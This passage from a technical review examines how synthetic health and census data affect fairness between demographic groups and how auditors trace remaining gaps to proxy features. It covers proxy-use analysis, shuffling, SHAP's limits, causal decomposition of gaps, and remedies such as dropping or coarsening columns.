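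The largest improvement on the law data was for CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tabular data that has no fairness mechanism. Its score rose 21.5 percent, from 0.75 to about 0.91, the score that DECAF had reached without further correction. But CTGAN's data had started with the lowest score, well below the 0.87 for the real data. Correction can raise the score more when a generator has made the data less fair, so the result does not show that synthetic data respond better to correction. Simply deleting race improved CTGAN's score by 17.7 percent, which fits the finding on the Adult data that deletion can help. However, the score does not measure demographic parity, and a high score is compatible with a large gap in predictions between groups.

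### Tests on health data

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, compared five generators on two health datasets, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. One dataset has 10,000 records and heart attack as the outcome, and the other has 1,879 patients and diabetes as the outcome. They generated each synthetic table 150 times, trained three kinds of classifier on it, and tested them on a fifth of the original records. The heart data came from an existing synthetic version of British primary-care records, so the test records for that dataset were also synthetic.

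They included DECAF but deliberately cut no edges in its causal graph, because they consider ethnicity important for diagnosis. The study therefore shows how generators affect ethnic groups without a fairness intervention, which is the control that other studies need, but it does not test a fairness mechanism against proxies.

| Training data | Heart attack, AUC | Diabetes, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.884 | 0.951 |
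| BayesBoost | 0.896 | 0.947 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.869 | 0.900 |
| CTGAN | 0.854 | 0.500 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.853 | 0.503 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.798 | 0.512 |

BayesBoost, which draws records from a causal-style graph and adds more of the patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, was the most useful for prediction and almost doubled some minority groups' share of the records. But on the heart data, classifiers trained on its output were further from equal error rates than those trained on the original records. On the paper's equalised-odds measure, where 1 means parity, the ratio for Black compared with Asian patients was between 1.50 and 1.71, depending on the classifier.

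In the diabetes results, an audit based on accuracy alone would have passed models that could not predict the disease. Random forests trained on DECAF's data found only 15 percent of diabetes cases, yet their accuracy was similar across ethnic groups, with ratios of at least 0.92. This is because a model that misses nearly every case is about equally accurate for groups in which diabetes is equally common. The forests' equalised-odds ratios were far from 1, at between 0.11 and 0.23 for some groups.

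Synthetic data can give a good equalised-odds result even when it omits a group. In Alattal and colleagues' example diabetes tables, the variational autoencoder generated no Asian patients. Classifiers trained on its data still came closest to the original records on equalised odds, measured relative to Asian patients. They had evidently learned patterns from other groups that also applied to Asian patients. Such patterns may not carry over for an illness that takes a different course in the missing group, so the analyst should count the patients in each group as well as test the predictions.

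Testing on real people has a weakness when the outcome is a doctor's judgement. *Memisis* (2026), a system for comparing generators of health data, uses a dataset on schizophrenia diagnosis that documents disparities between ethnic groups. Each of the six generators learned from 1,000 real rows and produced 500. Data from a diffusion model matched the original data on accuracy, with 94 percent of test patients classified correctly. The evaluation also compares false positive rates by race with the rate for White patients, and by race and sex together with the rate for White men. But if doctors have diagnosed schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with mood disorders, the test counts those diagnoses as correct, and a model that repeats the mistake scores better than one that avoids it. Mortality avoids this problem, so it is a better outcome for testing than diagnosis or treatment.

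Small datasets limit what these tests can show. In the heart-failure experiment by Nagesh and colleagues, the difference in predicted deaths between the sexes, before any fairness correction to the classifier, was 0.013 (standard deviation 0.046) with real training data and −0.043 (standard deviation 0.055) with synthetic data. The standard deviations are too large to determine whether the generator removed a gap, reversed it or left it unchanged.

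## Tracing a remaining gap to particular features

If a downstream model still treats real patients differently by ethnicity, the analyst needs to know which columns are responsible. A column can contribute to the gap only if it reveals something about ethnicity and the model's output depends on that column. For example, surnames reveal a lot about ethnicity, but they cannot contribute to the gap if the model's output doesn't depend on them.

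Both conditions can also hold without any discrimination, if the model uses a part of the column unrelated to ethnicity. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary banks in a segregated city.

| How the bank decides on loans | Offers go with race | Race or a stand-in affects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| By race | yes | yes |
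| By postcode, accepting mostly White areas | yes | yes |
| By postcode, accepting one mostly White and one mostly Black area | no | no |
| By postcode, accepting mostly White areas, plus people with little interest in a loan | no | yes |

Postcode reveals race in this city whatever the bank does, so testing the postcode column cannot tell the banks apart. Testing the offers cannot distinguish the bank that mixes areas from the one that hides its preference behind offers people will probably refuse, so the analyst has to examine the rule itself.

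An average measure of what a column reveals can also miss a few telling values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a column that was true for only 1 percent of people, about three-quarters of whom belonged to a group making up a fifth of the population. As a guide to group membership, the column had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Sharma instead finds the value, or range of values, where the group's share is highest and compares that share with a threshold:

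T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more often the value must occur inside the group than outside it. B is 5 for Medicaid in the hospital example and was 19 for the artificial proxy in MIMIC-III. Setting B at 19 gives a threshold of 95 percent for two equal groups and 68 percent for the Bt-GAN cohort's Black and White patients, so the test requires equally strong evidence for large and small groups. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) also links a proxy to particular values in a particular context, so a column can be a proxy for some people and not for others.

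These tests need reliable ethnicity labels. Sharma warns that the method fails for postcode when the analyst has inferred ethnicity from addresses, because postcode then helps to produce the label it is supposed to predict.

### Parts of a model that act as proxies

Datta and colleagues' method, proxy-use analysis, searches the inside of a model. A decision tree or formula is built from smaller expressions, such as "has Medicaid". The analyst proceeds as follows:

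1. List every expression in the model.
2. Measure its association with the protected attribute, as the mutual information divided by the information needed to specify both. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
3. Measure its influence, as the share of decisions that change when each person's value for the expression is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person.
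4. Flag the expressions that exceed a threshold on both measures, and have a human judge whether each use is acceptable.

For example, a model might give extra monitoring to all emergency patients, and to other patients only if they have Medicaid. If half of the patients in each insurance group are emergencies, the expression "has Medicaid" has an association with ethnicity of 0.08 and an influence of 0.15.

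Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data after deleting sex. The tree's first test was on family role, a strong proxy for sex, and their analysis flagged it. Their repair procedure replaces expressions with constants until none exceeds both thresholds, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. In this tree it replaced a test on education further down, which left the test on family role in place but with less influence. A model can therefore pass the analysis and still contain a weakened proxy.

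The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss many weak expressions that act together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve the second problem for linear models. They search every weighted combination of the model's terms,

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1,

where the β are the model's coefficients. Association is the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the predictions. In a model of violent crime in American communities, the input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Excusing any one input made little difference, because the others could form a proxy almost as strong.

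### Shuffling a column and removing its information

An analyst who can only submit records and read the predictions can shuffle one column among the test patients and measure the gap again. Shuffling insurance across both ethnic groups puts 18 percent of each on Medicaid, so the 4-point gap disappears for a model that uses only insurance. Shuffling within each ethnic group keeps each group's share on Medicaid the same and shows how much accuracy the model loses when insurance no longer matches the individual patient.

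Random shuffling creates implausible patients, such as a 30-year-old with an 80-year-old's insurance. Swapping values between similar people reduces this problem. *FairSHAP* (2025) identifies the columns that contribute most to discrimination and replaces their values with those of a matched record.

Shuffling a column understates its influence when another column holds the same information. The Adult data records education twice, as a category and as a number. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) report that shuffling changed 2 percent of a decision tree's predictions for one version and 8 percent for the other, while their own method, which removed the information about education from all the columns, changed 35 percent. Columns that duplicate each other should therefore be shuffled together.

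Adler and colleagues' method measures the influence of ethnicity by adjusting every other column until ethnicity can't be predicted from it. For a numerical column and two groups, it finds each patient's rank within their own group and substitutes the midpoint of the two groups' values at that rank. If the typical heart rate is 87 in one group and 84 in the other, a typical patient in either group gets 85.5. The analyst then runs the model on the adjusted records without retraining it. Adler and colleagues measured the change in accuracy or in the predictions, but the analyst can also use the same records to measure the parity gap. Shuffling sex or race changed practically none of the Adult tree's predictions, but removing the information about sex from all the columns changed 13 percent of them, and removing the information about race changed 8 percent.

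The adjustment treats one column at a time, so it does nothing about columns that reveal ethnicity only in combination.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also works by querying a model from outside. Its test models used race directly, along with sex and an age proxy in the Adult data, so the results do not show how well it would find a hidden proxy for race.

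### Why a low importance score for ethnicity is weak evidence

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues offered a different kind of evidence that Bt-GAN's data is fair. They used SHAP, a method that shares out each prediction among the input columns. SHAP adds the columns in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes when each one joins, and averages the changes. In a linear model, a column's share in its usual form is

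βⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ).

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues ranked the importance of ethnicity in a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital. Ethnicity ranked high for White patients when the model was trained on real records or on data from HealthGAN or FairGAN. It ranked lower, and more evenly across groups, when the model was trained on Bt-GAN data.

A two-feature linear model of the hospital example shows what such a score can miss. S is 1 for Black patients, P is 1 for patients on Medicaid, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

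| Predicted risk of death (%) | Average size of SHAP value, ethnicity | Average size of SHAP value, insurance | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4·S | 1.3 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 + 10·P | 0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 10 + 10·P − 4·S | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0 |

If a model relies on insurance instead of ethnicity, the importance of ethnicity falls to zero but the gap stays at 4 points. The model with no gap gives ethnicity as much importance as the model that uses only ethnicity, because it uses ethnicity to cancel the effect of insurance. A model would learn this formula from the synthetic table in which every Black patient's risk was 4 points lower. The parity gap that Ramachandranpillai and colleagues measured is therefore much better evidence than their ranking.

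This also happens with real data. In *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues retrained a model on the Adult data with a penalty that reduced the influence of sex to zero. More than 98 percent of the predictions stayed the same, and the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Marital status and family role became more important. In Cesaro and Cozman's *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019), which Ramachandranpillai and colleagues followed, a correction for bias made race less important on the Adult data and raised age from sixth to fourth in importance. Cesaro and Cozman concede that SHAP values give little insight into how variables are related.

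A SHAP value of zero for ethnicity does not prove parity, even in a model with only one other input. In the earlier urgency score example, all White patients score 2 and Black patients score 1 or 3. If a model predicts risk from the score alone, ethnicity has a SHAP value of zero, but a cut-off of 3 selects half of the Black patients and no White patients. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a similar counterexample, in which the protected attribute is the square of the feature that the model uses.

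Rankings of correlated features are also unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model accurately, survive retraining and put every pair in order. Retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can reverse the ranking, even if each ranking is right for its own model. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent, but this method reports interchangeable features as tied. In an audit, a tie between postcode and insurance is useful because it indicates that removing one will probably shift the gap to the other.

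### Dividing the gap among features and routes

Begley and colleagues apply the same sharing rule to the parity gap instead of to individual predictions. In a linear model, each column contributes its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages. For 10 + 10·P − 4·S, insurance contributes 10 × 0.4 = 4 points and ethnicity contributes −4. The contributions always add up to the gap, even if a developer moves them between columns. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add statistical tests to this approach and find that age, working hours and marital status generate the gap between the sexes in the census income data.

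A division by column still leaves open how the groups came to differ in that column. Returning to the causal equations used for the lender, suppose that Medicaid raises a patient's illness score X by 0.5, perhaps through poorer access to care, and that being Black raises it by 0.1 in other ways. The groups' average scores then differ by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the model predicts 2·P + 10·X plus a constant, its gap is 3.8 points:

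By column: 2 × 0.4 (insurance) + 10 × 0.3 (illness) = 0.8 + 3.0.

By causal route: (2 + 10 × 0.5) × 0.4 (through insurance) + 10 × 0.1 (other routes to illness) = 2.8 + 1.0.

Insurance accounts for little of the gap in the first calculation and most of it in the second. An auditor who accepts illness as a legitimate reason for a difference, whatever caused the illness, would object to 0.8 points. An auditor who rejects every effect of insurance would object to 2.8 points. The division by route depends on the causal graph, so an auditor who thinks that illness leads to Medicaid, rather than the reverse, would reject it.

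### Dropping, coarsening, adjusting or keeping a feature

Whatever the remedy, the analyst should retrain the model and measure the gap again, because influence can move.

**Dropping the column** is the simplest remedy. In the last example, dropping insurance removes at most 0.8 of the 3.8 points, and retraining restores part of that because the model then relies more on the illness score. How much accuracy this loses depends on how well the other columns can replace the dropped one. In Sharma's test on Californian income data, dropping education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

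**Coarsening** merges the values that reveal the most about the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues say that the ideal repair for their Adult tree would remove the indications of sex from family role, for example by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". The model could still learn that married people earn more, but marital status contributed heavily to the gap in Begley and colleagues' model, so some of the gap would probably remain. Sharma's example is the length of a credit history, which reveals age. Capping long histories hides which applicants are oldest but also discards the differences among those histories.

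**Adjusting the values** keeps more detail. Adler and colleagues' midpoint method can be a remedy as well as a test, but it needs each new patient's ethnicity and gives different values to patients who have the same reading but different ethnicities. The disparate impact remover adjusts columns in this way before training, and it did slightly worse than no correction in the earlier comparison.

Sharma's alternative uses ethnicity only during development. A model learns a correction from the other columns and adds it to the proxy, so that no group dominates any range of the adjusted values. The next table shows the result for education, which Sharma identified as a proxy for the census category "some other race".

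| Education column | Group's share where it is highest | Gain in AUC over dropping the column |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Dropped | 11.4% | 0 |

The downstream model receives both the adjusted education column and the columns used to calculate the correction. A flexible model can work out the correction, undo it and recover the original education level. Together, the columns contain as much information about ethnicity as before, which may partly explain why accuracy falls so little. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses single proxies, not sets of features, and that its legal status is unsettled. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has applied for patents on the technique.

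**Keeping the feature as admissible** does not reduce accuracy, but it leaves the feature's part of the gap in place. Yeom and colleagues set two conditions for excusing a combination of inputs that acts as a proxy because it contains one accepted input. The combination must not be a proxy without that input, and the full combination must not be much more closely associated with ethnicity than the input is alone. They tested this on a linear copy of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. With gang membership accepted, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so much of the proxy use came from gang membership. Whether to accept gang membership is a separate judgement, since police records of it may depend on whom the police stop. As with emergency admission, the analyst should publish the gap with and without the feature's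 contribution.
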